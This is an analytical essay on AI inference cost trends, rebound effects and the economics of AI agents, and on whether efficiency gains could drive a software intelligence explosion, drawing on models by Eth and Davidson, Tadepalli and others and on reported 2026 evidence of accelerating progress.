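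An efficiency gain has to be measured across the whole service before it is compared with a cost trend. If a kernel takes up 20% of the running time, making it ten times faster speeds up the whole service by only about 1.22×, by Amdahl's law. On a trend of 3× per year, that equals about two months of progress, while a tenfold speedup of the whole service would equal about two years.

### Counting the same gain twice

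The measured trend in inference cost already includes gains from better kernels and schedulers, because engineers were improving both throughout the years it covers. Further gains of this kind are part of what will keep the trend going, so a forecast that extrapolates the trend and then adds the known headroom counts those gains twice.

Suppose the computation for a given task falls threefold a year, with better serving software contributing a factor of 1.5 and better models a factor of 2. Suppose also that serving software has a factor of 3 left before it reaches its limit. At the usual pace, that headroom lasts ln 3 / ln 1.5 = 2.7 years, after which only better models remain and the trend slows to twofold a year. If AI agents release all of it in the first year instead, the total saving looks like this:

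| Time from now | Headroom released at the usual pace | All released in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3× | 6× |
| 2 years | 9× | 12× |
| 2.7 years | 20× | 20× |
| 4 years | 48× | 48× |

The fast release brings savings forward, but it raises the two-year figure by only a third, from 9× to 12×, and doesn't change the four-year figure. A forecaster who multiplied the two-year trend by the headroom would get 27× instead.

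So headroom should raise a forecast only if there is reason to expect people or AI systems to use it up faster than before. AI-written kernels might be such a reason, although a trend measured through mid-2026 already includes gains from some of them. Over longer periods, limited headroom is a reason to expect the trend to slow.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

All of this concerns the cost of a fixed capability, but heavy users tend to move to better models and give them harder work.

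Gundlach and colleagues estimated the cost of running the best-scoring model at each date on three benchmarks. That cost rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Over roughly the same period, a fixed score became 5 to 10 times cheaper to reach each year. Both can happen if, in their example, inference becomes 10 times cheaper but a slightly better score takes 100 times as much inference, so the record score costs 10 times as much as before. The 3-fold to 18-fold range is rough because their frontier group contains only seven models on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other two benchmarks.

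Both the size of models and the number of tokens per task have grown. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that over about seven years the number of weights grew 4,000-fold and the number of times a model runs in each task grew 100,000-fold. Multiplying these gives a 400-million-fold increase, or about 17-fold a year. That overstates the growth in computation, because many recent models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, but the growth is still large enough that costs could rise despite large gains in efficiency.

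The number of tokens needed to reach a given capability can fall. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026). The cost fell only about threefold, so each of GPT-5.2's tokens must have cost nearly three times as much as o4-mini's.

A new model can also be cheaper to use than the one it replaces. Claude Opus 5.5 costs customers 40% less per task than Opus 5, according to Anthropic's stock-market filing, as reported in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). The figure is Anthropic's account of its own product, but it is a reason not to extend the 3-fold to 18-fold rise very far. At 18-fold a year, a $100 benchmark run would cost $32,400 after two more years, and few customers would pay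 that for a slightly better score.

### What AI companies spend

Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure reached an annual rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in 2023. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that this spending grew 4-fold a year at Anthropic and 3-fold at OpenAI. OpenAI had committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

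These totals cover more than serving customers. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) reports that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments, rather than to serving customers or final training runs. A rising compute bill is therefore only weak evidence that inference is becoming more expensive.

Anthropic's revenue grew about twelvefold over the year (up 1,127%), while its compute and infrastructure costs grew nearly fivefold (up 382%), according to *앤트로픽, 3분기 순손실 2분기 대비 65% ↓⋯매출 46.7% ↑* (정, 2026), a Korean news report on the company's November filing. In the latest quarter, however, costs rose faster than revenue because of expensive short-term contracts.

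Growth of this kind can't last long. If it quadrupled each year, Anthropic's $40 billion would become $640 billion in two years. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies together expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* projected in June that investment by five of them would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

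Anthropic's commitments also suggest that its spending will grow more slowly. They total $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due within 12 months of September 2026. If its spending kept growing 4-fold a year, it would spend roughly $100 billion in those 12 months. Either growth is about to slow or Anthropic will have to keep buying a lot of capacity at short notice.

### The rebound effect

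When something becomes cheaper, people use more of it, which cancels part of the saving. Economists call this the rebound effect. Suppose a customer pays $100 for 100 tasks and the cost per task falls by 40%. The same work now costs $60. If the customer responds by doing 130 tasks, the bill is $78, so the extra use cancels 45% of the saving. At 167 tasks or more, the bill is higher than the original $100. This is called the Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal in 1865.

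Axios calls AI a classic case of lower prices raising total spending, because computing costs are plummeting while spending climbs. Spending has certainly risen, but that doesn't show that lower prices caused the increase. Models also became more capable, and many people started using AI for the first time. *The Epoch Brief - October 8, 2026* (Stewart, 2026) reports that near-daily use more than doubled, which could have happened at constant prices.

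Anthropic's accounts show how hard it is to separate the causes. According to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026), the company's revenue rose from $11.6 billion to $17.0 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026, even though price reductions on new models and contractual discounts reduced it by about $600 million. At the old prices, revenue would have been about $17.6 billion, so usage valued at those prices grew by around half while prices fell by a little over 3%. A price cut that small can't plausibly explain that much growth in usage.

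But the 3% leaves out any increase in what customers get for the same money. If Opus 5.5 does a task for 40% less than Opus 5, customers are getting a much larger price cut than Anthropic's discounts alone, and the rebound could be large. Figures on usage by model and type of task might show whether it is. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) argue in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* that the company should disclose more operating data of this kind.

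A shortage of chips makes the rebound stronger. An operator that needs fewer chips for its existing customers can use the rest to serve people it would otherwise have turned away, so it generates more tokens at the same total cost. Axios reported in April 2026 that the industry still wasn't buying enough compute to meet demand. But supply is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the capacity of the world's chips to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold.

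Users can also use an efficiency gain to get higher quality instead of lower bills. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. If customers insist on the best models, they forgo much of the saving that cheaper models make possible.

Total spending on inference will probably keep rising for the next year or two, even if every task becomes much cheaper. It is still largely unknown how much of that rise lower prices will cause.

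### Ord and Epoch AI on hard tasks

Ord and Epoch AI disagree about whether high running costs will hold back the use of AI for difficult work. METR measures each model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes with a success rate of 50%. Ord divides the model's cost for a task of that length by the hours a person would need, which gives an "hourly" cost that can be compared with a person's wage.

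He read these costs off a METR chart of time horizon against money spent, which puts a human software engineer at $120 an hour. At the cheapest point on each model's curve, the hourly cost ranges from $0.40 for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Models cost much more per hour near the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 costs about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 costs $350 an hour at its full horizon of an hour and a half.

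The models with longer horizons also tended to cost more per hour. Ord takes this as moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and concludes that practical use will lag further and further behind METR's headline trend. He notes that the chart covers few models and that METR seems to have estimated prices for the OpenAI models, the most expensive on the chart, from an earlier model's prices.

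The method may also exaggerate the cost. Every task in METR's chart has the same maximum budget, and a model's horizon depends partly on its successes at tasks longer than that horizon. If reaching a horizon of 90 minutes takes a budget large enough for some four-hour tasks, dividing that budget by 90 minutes overstates the hourly cost.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that a rise in cost is not always a loss of efficiency. Suppose one model spends $2 on a task that takes a person an hour, and its successor spends $16 on a task that takes eight hours. The cost per task has risen eightfold, but if the person is paid $120 an hour, both models cost 1.7% as much as the person. AI would become less competitive with human labour only if that percentage rose.

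Ord also argues that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, helps largely because the model learns to use longer chains of reasoning. The company pays for training once, but the longer reasoning adds to the cost of every use. In OpenAI's published chart for its o1 model, 100 times as much inference raised a mathematics score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. Raising the score from 20% to 80% by training alone would therefore take two such steps, or 10,000 times the computation.

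Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need more steps and that the initial cost can be high, but expects the cost to fall quickly. Ord's comparison includes only models that were the best available when they came out, so it doesn't show how much cheaper the same ability becomes later. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. If the first AI able to copy a complex web interface cost $50,000 to run on that task, a 10-fold annual fall would bring the cost to $5,000 after one year and $500 after two.

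Epoch AI also considers the figure of 10,000 weak, because it comes from a few points on a chart with no numbers on its horizontal axis. Better training methods may also have improved the returns since that chart was made. But Epoch AI warns, against its own argument, that very small models may never become good agents, and that the small models behind many price falls do disproportionately well on benchmarks.

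The two positions are partly compatible, as the formula for converting headroom into years shows. If a new ability at first costs R times as much as a person, and its cost falls by a factor of g each year, it will cost the same as a person after ln(R) / ln(g) years. For o3 at $350 an hour, R is 2.9, so with a 5-fold yearly fall the wait is eight months. If R stays the same for each new ability, affordable AI stays eight months behind the frontier. If R triples every year, as it might if Ord is right, the wait grows by ln 3 / ln 5 = 0.68 years each year. Affordable AI would then advance at only about 60% of the frontier's speed, even though each ability would still become affordable fairly soon.

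The dispute is therefore mostly about whether AI's cost is rising as a share of human cost. Ord's evidence that it is rising is limited, and his critics' distinction between harder tasks and less efficient ones removes part of that evidence. But Epoch AI's examples of falling prices don't refute his claim, since they show how prices change after a model first reaches an ability.

*Agent economics*, a back-of-the-envelope model, gives a stronger version of Ord's argument. It assumes that an agent's chance of success falls exponentially with the length of the task. If that chance halves with every extra hour, an eight-hour task takes 256 attempts on average, while a person's cost rises only in proportion to the hours. An agent that costs a fortieth as much per hour as a person is then cheaper only for tasks shorter than about 5.3 hours, because 2 to the power 5.3 is about 40. Making the agent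 ten times cheaper raises this limit to only 8.6 hours. Doubling its reliability at the original price, so that the chance of success halves every two hours, would raise the limit to 10.6 hours.

This probably understates how useful lower prices are, because it assumes that the agent has to start over after each failure. If a test halfway through could catch errors, each half of the eight-hour task would take 16 attempts on average, and the cost would be a sixteenth as high. Cheap attempts can make up for a lot of unreliability when an agent can check its work in stages.

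Longer tasks may also be worth more per hour than shorter ones. A participant in *The scaling sequence discussion thread with Toby Ord* calls it implausible that a task twice as long is exactly twice as valuable. A company might pay more per hour for an agent that can finish a whole project than for one that needs a person to join the pieces.

### The lag to consumer hardware

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models that run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures, including GPQA Diamond and a ranking based on people's preferences. This fits with the fast fall in prices for newly reached scores. If customers will soon be able to run something similar at home, a company can charge a high price for a new ability only for a limited time.

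The lag is probably longer for work that depends on knowing many facts. A card with 32 gigabytes of memory can hold at most 64 billion weights at four bits each, with no room left for the cache, while Kimi K2.6 has a trillion. Li's tests showed that small models of a given size have hardly improved at factual recall.

Running a model at home also isn't necessarily cheaper. A home computer usually serves one person, so it can't share each read of the weights among hundreds of users. If it draws 500 watts and produces 50 tokens a second, a million tokens cost $0.42 in electricity alone at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. On DeepSeek's decoding chips, a million tokens cost about $0.30, including rent. The main advantages of running a model at home are privacy and independence from the provider.

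### Forecasting two years ahead

A forecast should start from the cost of a success today, including the failed attempts. It should then account for how long models have been able to do the task. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall 75-fold a year for new scores and 4.7-fold a year for two-year-old scores. If the rate slows steadily from the first to the second, the price falls about 350-fold over the first two years. Their average of 13-fold a year would give 169-fold over the same period, and the later rate would give 22-fold.

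These figures are for benchmarks, and practical work probably gets cheaper more slowly. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that costs on GPQA Diamond fall 5.3-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 2.4 to 11.5. Over two years, that gives a 28-fold fall, with a range of 6 to 133. At the slow end, Zhu's market-wide index would give a fall of less than 3-fold over the same period. The following ranges are judgements based on these numbers and are meant to contain the true value about four times in five.

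| Capability | Central estimate of the two-year fall | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A benchmark score that a model has just reached | 150× | 25× to 350× |
| Practical work that a model has just become able to do | 30× | 6× to 130× |
| Practical work that several models already do | 8× | 3× to 25× |

If AI agents made the remaining software efficiency gains unusually fast, the two-year fall might be about a third larger, as in the earlier example. A worse chip shortage would make it smaller.

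The cost of any human labour that the task still needs has to be added separately, because it doesn't follow the trend. Epoch AI's example of a $50,000 web interface belongs in the second row. After two years, the AI's part would cost about $1,700 (range $380 to $8,300). If checking the result takes $500 of a person's time, the total is about $2,200 (range $900 to $8,800). If a contractor charges $10,000 for the same job, the AI would become cheaper after about a year on the central estimate, eight months at the fast end of the range and nearly two years at the slow end.

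## What efficiency gains mean for forecasts of capability

The fourth premise is that cheaper capability should change forecasts of AI progress. The known room for efficiency gains changes the timing of cost forecasts by months. Capability forecasts could change by much more if cheap inference helps people or AI systems build better models, which then find further savings. An AI company can use cheap inference to increase capability by letting a model think longer about each problem, giving it more practice in training, or running more AI researchers on the same chips.

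### Three uses for a saving

A twofold efficiency gain lets a model write twice as many tokens per problem for the same money. In OpenAI's chart for o1, each doubling of inference compute raised the score on a mathematics test by about 9 points, assuming every doubling had the same effect. Scores probably improve less on questions that depend on facts the model never stored, because longer thinking can't supply them.

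Cheap inference also helps with reinforcement learning, because the model has to write many attempts at each problem. If writing them accounts for 70% of the training cost and becomes twice as fast, the same budget pays for 1.54 times as much training, by Amdahl's law. OpenAI's o1 results suggest that the extra training would add about 3 points.

The third use has the largest potential effect. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the chips produced from 2025 through 2027. It uses projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production, to calculate how many GB300 chips could be made, then multiplies by the number of agent sessions each chip can run at once. Today's best models, running day and night, would work as many hours a week as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. The United States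 has about 100 million knowledge workers. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run 1.9 billion agents, which would match the hours of 8 billion full-time workers.

One percent of the lower estimate would be 1.4 million full-time researchers. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, guess that only hundreds of thousands of people worldwide do research on AI software. But Li and Bye count hours, and an hour of an agent's time may contribute little to research. In Epoch AI's October newsletter, Stewart reports that frontier models cannot yet automate AI research, based on a new test called InnovationEval.

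Some capability forecasts depend directly on efficiency. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent AIs at 50 times human speed on 6% of its chips. The forecast assumes significant progress in algorithmic efficiency during that year. With half the efficiency, the same chips would run half as many AIs at that speed.

Doubling the output of every chip would double the number of agents, but chip production is already raising that number quickly. At the growth rate in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, doubling output through better software would add as much capacity as five and a half months of that growth.

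Its effect on capability seems to be smaller still. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses older studies to compare better AI researchers with more of them. Its figures imply that one extra point on the index is worth as much to research as 16% to 35% more inference, so doubling inference is worth 2.3 to 4.6 points. Based on the paper's estimates of growth in training computation and algorithmic efficiency, the index should rise by about 17 points a year, so the doubling would equal roughly two to three months of progress. This conversion is rough because it combines two studies that used different tasks and generations of models.

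### A loop that speeds up or fizzles

A few months is a small change. The larger claim is that AI could start a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress driven by better software, without more chips or human researchers.

Eth and Davidson explain the idea with a toy model. One AI researcher takes up all the available chips and writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of the software, so the same chips can then run two AI researchers. What happens next depends on how many papers the following doublings take:

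| | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers needed triple each time | 2 papers, 2 months | 6 papers, 3 months | 18 papers, 4.5 months |
| Papers needed rise by half each time | 2 papers, 2 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months | 4.5 papers, 1.1 months |

In the first row, each doubling takes 50% longer than the one before, so progress keeps slowing. In the second, each doubling takes 25% less time than the one before. Any number of doublings then fits within eight months, so the toy model reaches infinite efficiency at eight months, though real software would reach some limit first.

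Economists describe the balance between these effects with the returns to research, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if the returns are above 1 and slows if they are below 1, though it can still be fast for a while. Eth and Davidson calculate that if the first doubling takes a month and the returns are 0.7, software improves about 30-fold in the first year.

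### Tadepalli's two conditions

The toy model treats having more AI researchers as a substitute for having better ones. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, considers this implausible. It would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli therefore separates capability, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, the amount of work that a unit of computation does on those tasks. Doing the same task better also counts as efficiency. The research capacity of a company is

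R = [α^(1/σ) × X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here α is the share of tasks that AI can do and L is the amount of human labour. X is effective compute, the amount of work the AI researchers can do, in the same units as L. The elasticity of substitution, σ, describes how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. When σ is 0, extra work doesn't help at all, and at 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, it helps only partly. The formula holds while α is no greater than X / (L + X). Above that, people also work on the automated tasks, and capacity is L + X.

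Suppose AI can do 80% of the tasks and effective compute is ten times human labour, so L = 1 and X = 10. The AI term is 0.8^1.639 × 10^−0.639 = 0.1591, and the human term is 0.2^1.639 = 0.0715. Their sum is 0.2306, and raising it to the power −1.564 gives 9.9, so the company can do 9.9 times as much research as its people could alone.

If efficiency triples, X becomes 30 and the AI term falls to 0.0788. Capacity rises to 19.4, so three times the efficiency gives slightly less than twice the research. The same formula gives the effect of other changes:

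| Change from the starting point | Effective compute | Tasks AI can do | Research capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 80% | 9.9 |
| Efficiency tripled | 30 | 80% | 19.4 |
| Efficiency tripled twice | 90 | 80% | 31.3 |
| Efficiency without limit | unlimited | 80% | 62 |
| Half the remaining tasks automated | 10 | 90% | 11.0 |
| Efficiency tripled and half the remaining tasks automated | 30 | 90% | 28.1 |

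Further efficiency gains add less and less research because people still have to do a fifth of the tasks. Automating more tasks without raising efficiency also adds very little, because the same chips are spread across more work. Making both changes gives 2.8 times as much research, well above the 2.2 times expected from multiplying their separate gains.

In Tadepalli's model, each improvement in AI also takes more research than the last. An explosion then requires two ratios to exceed 1:

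efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research input

capability returns = rate at which the human-only share of tasks shrinks / ((1 − σ) × growth of research input)

Each doubling of cumulative research must therefore more than double both the work a chip can do and the ceiling that human-only tasks place on research, which was 62 in the example. If only efficiency grows fast enough, people become the bottleneck, and if only capability does, the company runs short of computation for the tasks it has automated.

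### How close the estimates are to the threshold

Tadepalli estimates efficiency growth by averaging four published rates. Half the weight goes to the 3.2-fold yearly fall in computation that Gundlach and colleagues inferred from GPQA prices, and the rest to three studies of training. The result is 0.92 log points a year, or 2.5-fold. As a proxy for research input, Tadepalli uses staff numbers at the leading laboratories, which grow by 0.86 log points a year. Efficiency returns are therefore 0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07.

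Nobody has a list of all AI research tasks, so Tadepalli estimates capability growth from METR's time horizons. These have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is growth of 1.93 log points a year, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software. The lengths of METR's test tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that AI couldn't yet do. Together, these figures give capability returns of 3.45.

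The 60% is weak evidence because it comes from just 15 tasks, each of which took people more than four hours. Including all tasks longer than an hour would lower the capability returns to about 1.4, which is still above the threshold.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
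| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Both | | | 49% |

Tadepalli stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on which studies went into the ranges, and many of those studies describe years when AI did little research. The simulations are more informative about which condition is harder to meet. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of simulations. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency growth and in none of the slowest fifth.

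Reasonable changes to the inputs can move the central estimate across the threshold. Using only Gundlach and colleagues' estimate would raise efficiency returns to 1.36. If new chips improve inference so much that algorithms account for only a 2.3-fold yearly fall, the returns drop to 0.97. Tadepalli also considers a broader measure of research input that includes the growing amount of computation companies use for experiments. This measure grows by 1.15 log points a year, which lowers the returns to 0.80.

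An error in the price studies' hardware adjustment barely matters to a customer, who pays the same price either way, but it can determine whether the model predicts an explosion.

### From headroom to growth

An explosion in capability depends on how fast software efficiency keeps growing. Using up the headroom in today's software raises efficiency only once, so that headroom is much weaker evidence for an explosion than it first appears.

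If an engineer doubles the speed of the serving software at the start of Eth and Davidson's toy model, the chips run twice as many AI researchers from then on. In the fizzling case, the doublings take 1, 1.5 and 2.25 months instead of 2, 3 and 4.5, but each still takes 50% longer than the one before. In the accelerating case, the explosion would have come anyway, and the one-off gain brings it forward from eight months to four.

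The loop could keep going only if efficiency gains didn't run out. Tadepalli assumes that a 1% improvement in technology always raises efficiency by the same percentage, however high efficiency already is. This can't be true of kernels. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, a kernel already at 50% of the possible efficiency can at most double. A threefold gain in a whole service, at the top of what well-run operators have achieved, is 1.6 doublings, so an accelerating loop would use it up before completing its second doubling.

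The effect on the returns can be large. In the earlier example of a threefold yearly fall in computation, serving software contributed a factor of 1.5 and better models a factor of 2. At Tadepalli's rate of growth in research input, the threefold fall implies efficiency returns of 1.28. Once serving software reaches its limit, only the twofold gain from better models remains, and the returns drop to 0.81 unless progress on models has sped up in the meantime.

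Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a "growth spurt". It can happen even without a hard limit if AI improves only some of the necessary work, because Amdahl's law then caps the total gain. The acceleration would continue only if AI started improving the rest.

They expect AI to help most with work whose results are easy to check, such as optimising inference, and less with designing new model architectures. Kernel work is therefore among the easiest research to automate, but its potential gains are also among the smallest. A long acceleration would need a steady supply of better models.

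The known room for improvement in inference efficiency is therefore a reason to expect a given capability a few months earlier. Expecting an explosion in capability requires evidence about how efficient the models themselves can become, and nobody knows that limit.

### The case for returns above one

Eth and Davidson estimate a 30% to 60% chance of an intelligence explosion once AI can do all the work of AI research, assuming the number of chips stays fixed and nobody deliberately slows progress.

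Their main evidence is past progress in software. For image recognition, Epoch AI estimates returns of 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for related fields include 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson adjust these upwards for two reasons. Better training methods combine with gains from prompting and from the software around a model, which might double the returns. Counting new capabilities that efficiency measures miss might double them again. This gives a range of 1 to 4, which they lower to 0.5 to 2 because an explosion would have to happen without the growth in computing power that accompanied past progress.

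The estimates depend heavily on the adjustments. Without the upward ones, the estimate for image recognition would be only slightly above 1, and halving it for fixed hardware would bring it to 0.7. Other estimates also fall on both sides of the threshold. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use a central value of 1.2, and Tadepalli gives their range as 0.4 to 3.6.

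Most of these studies measure training efficiency. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out that the number of AI researchers a company can run depends most directly on inference efficiency, and that nobody knows whether research improves training and inference at similar rates. Tadepalli's estimate partly answers this criticism, since it gives half its weight to inference prices and half to training.

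Eth and Davidson agree that returns must eventually fall to zero, since a fixed set of chips can do only so much, but they doubt that this limit is close. A human brain doing 10¹⁵ operations a second for 30 years would use about 10²⁴ operations to reach productive adulthood, while the largest AI training runs at the time used nearly 10²⁶. That would leave room for a hundredfold improvement in training. But Carlsmith's range for the brain's operations per second is so wide that the same comparison could give a factor of 10,000 or no room for improvement. The comparison also assumes that evolution's contribution to the brain needs no equivalent in training.

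Another obstacle is that training each new model can take months. Eth and Davidson reply that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 75% as long as the one before, any number of runs fits into eight months. At 90%, the total is 20 months. Training time would then delay an explosion rather than prevent it. The reply works only if the rest of each gain keeps returns above 1.

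### Whether experiments need more chips

AI researchers also need computation to test their ideas. If a company has a million AI researchers but only enough chips for ten large experiments, most of the researchers may have little to do. Tadepalli's model leaves out this need because all of its computation goes to running AI researchers.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well researchers can replace computation, using figures on staff, wages and computing for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computation became cheaper relative to wages, the companies bought more of it per employee. The strength of this response gives the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computation, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually stops progress.

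The answer depends entirely on how they count computation:

| What researchers need | Elasticity of substitution | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Any research computation | 2.58 | Researchers can replace it |
| Experiments near the size of the largest models | −0.10, indistinguishable from zero | Researchers can't replace them |

Each unit of computation became much cheaper over the decade, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment at their scale became more expensive. The same purchases therefore look like easy substitution in the first row and none in the second.

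Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much computation for research as for training. But Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computation in 2024 for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed over time, both elasticities could be wrong.

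More efficient algorithms should reduce the compute that experiments need, as Eth and Davidson argue. If a researcher could train a model like GPT-3 on a laptop, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments of that size. But under Whitfill and Wu's second model, a company may not be able to run more experiments at the scale of its next model. Suppose it has enough research chips for four such experiments. A tenfold efficiency gain would let it run 40 experiments like last year's. If it also uses the gain to train a more capable model on the same budget, though, it can still run only four experiments at the new scale.

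Much therefore depends on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computation. AI researchers could also find bugs before an experiment starts, stop unpromising runs early and choose their tests more carefully. But small tests might have understated the transformer's advantage, which grew with scale in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments.

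A shortage of chips for experiments would have little effect on kernel and scheduling work, since an agent can test a new kernel on a single chip in seconds. It would do more to slow research on model designs, which are further from their efficiency limit than kernels and scheduling are.

This objection makes a long software-only explosion less likely, though the evidence is too weak to rule one out. It applies less to the next few years, because companies are adding chips quickly. Bogaart and colleagues report that quarterly additions to AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

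### Signs of acceleration in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues have tried to measure the current strength of the feedback loop. They multiply three factors: how much a given increase in research improves algorithms, how much one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raises research productivity, and how many points a given improvement in algorithms adds to the index. They estimate the first at 1 and the third at 6.5, so a self-sustaining acceleration would require each extra point to raise research productivity by at least 15% (1 / 6.5 = 0.154). Based on engineers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point has raised productivity by about 9% since coding agents appeared. The loop is therefore at about 60% of the required strength, although it seems to be getting stronger.

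This result depends on efficiency as much as Tadepalli's does. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples every year, but also list an estimate of tenfold. With that figure and the same growth in research, the threshold falls from 15% to about 7%, which the measured 9% would already exceed. Engineers' reports are also a poor measure of total research output, because someone who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

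The clearest public sign of an acceleration is OpenAI's record of its pretraining loss, released in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026). This loss measures how badly the company's base models predict unseen text, in this case OpenAI's own code. METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026) that the loss has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025. Ordinary scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

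An acceleration of this size is hard to dismiss, but its cause is unclear. AI researchers may have found better training methods. A few large discoveries, better data or much bigger training runs could also have lowered the loss, and none of these would necessarily lead to further acceleration. OpenAI's computing power was also growing during this period, so the record can't show what would happen with a fixed number of chips. OpenAI suggests that AI could conceivably produce a rapid succession of many advances in pretraining as early as 2027.

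Faster progress at predicting code may also be weak evidence of progress at other work. Cunningham and colleagues warn of a narrow acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most jobs. The feedback loop requires only the skills that help with AI research. A forecast of when AI could run a business or manage a construction project would need separate evidence.

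Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported no significant speed-up in its AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, did better than the trend, which the company attributed to more computation and organisational investment.

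Less than two months later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, November 2026). The two statements can both be true, because things may have changed since the October report, or because AI may contribute a lot to each new model without making progress accelerate from one model to the next. By Cunningham and colleagues' estimate, a loop at 60% of the required strength already adds to progress but can't sustain an acceleration without more chips or people.

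Outside measurements also show that progress is still rapid, with some recent evidence that it is getting faster. Stewart reported in October that the Epoch Capabilities Index was still rising on trend. A month later, Bogaart and colleagues reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174 points, higher than the trend before GPT-6 Astra predicted. One score above a trend could have many causes. Several such scores, from companies whose computing power had not grown unusually fast, would be much better evidence that AI research is speeding itself up.
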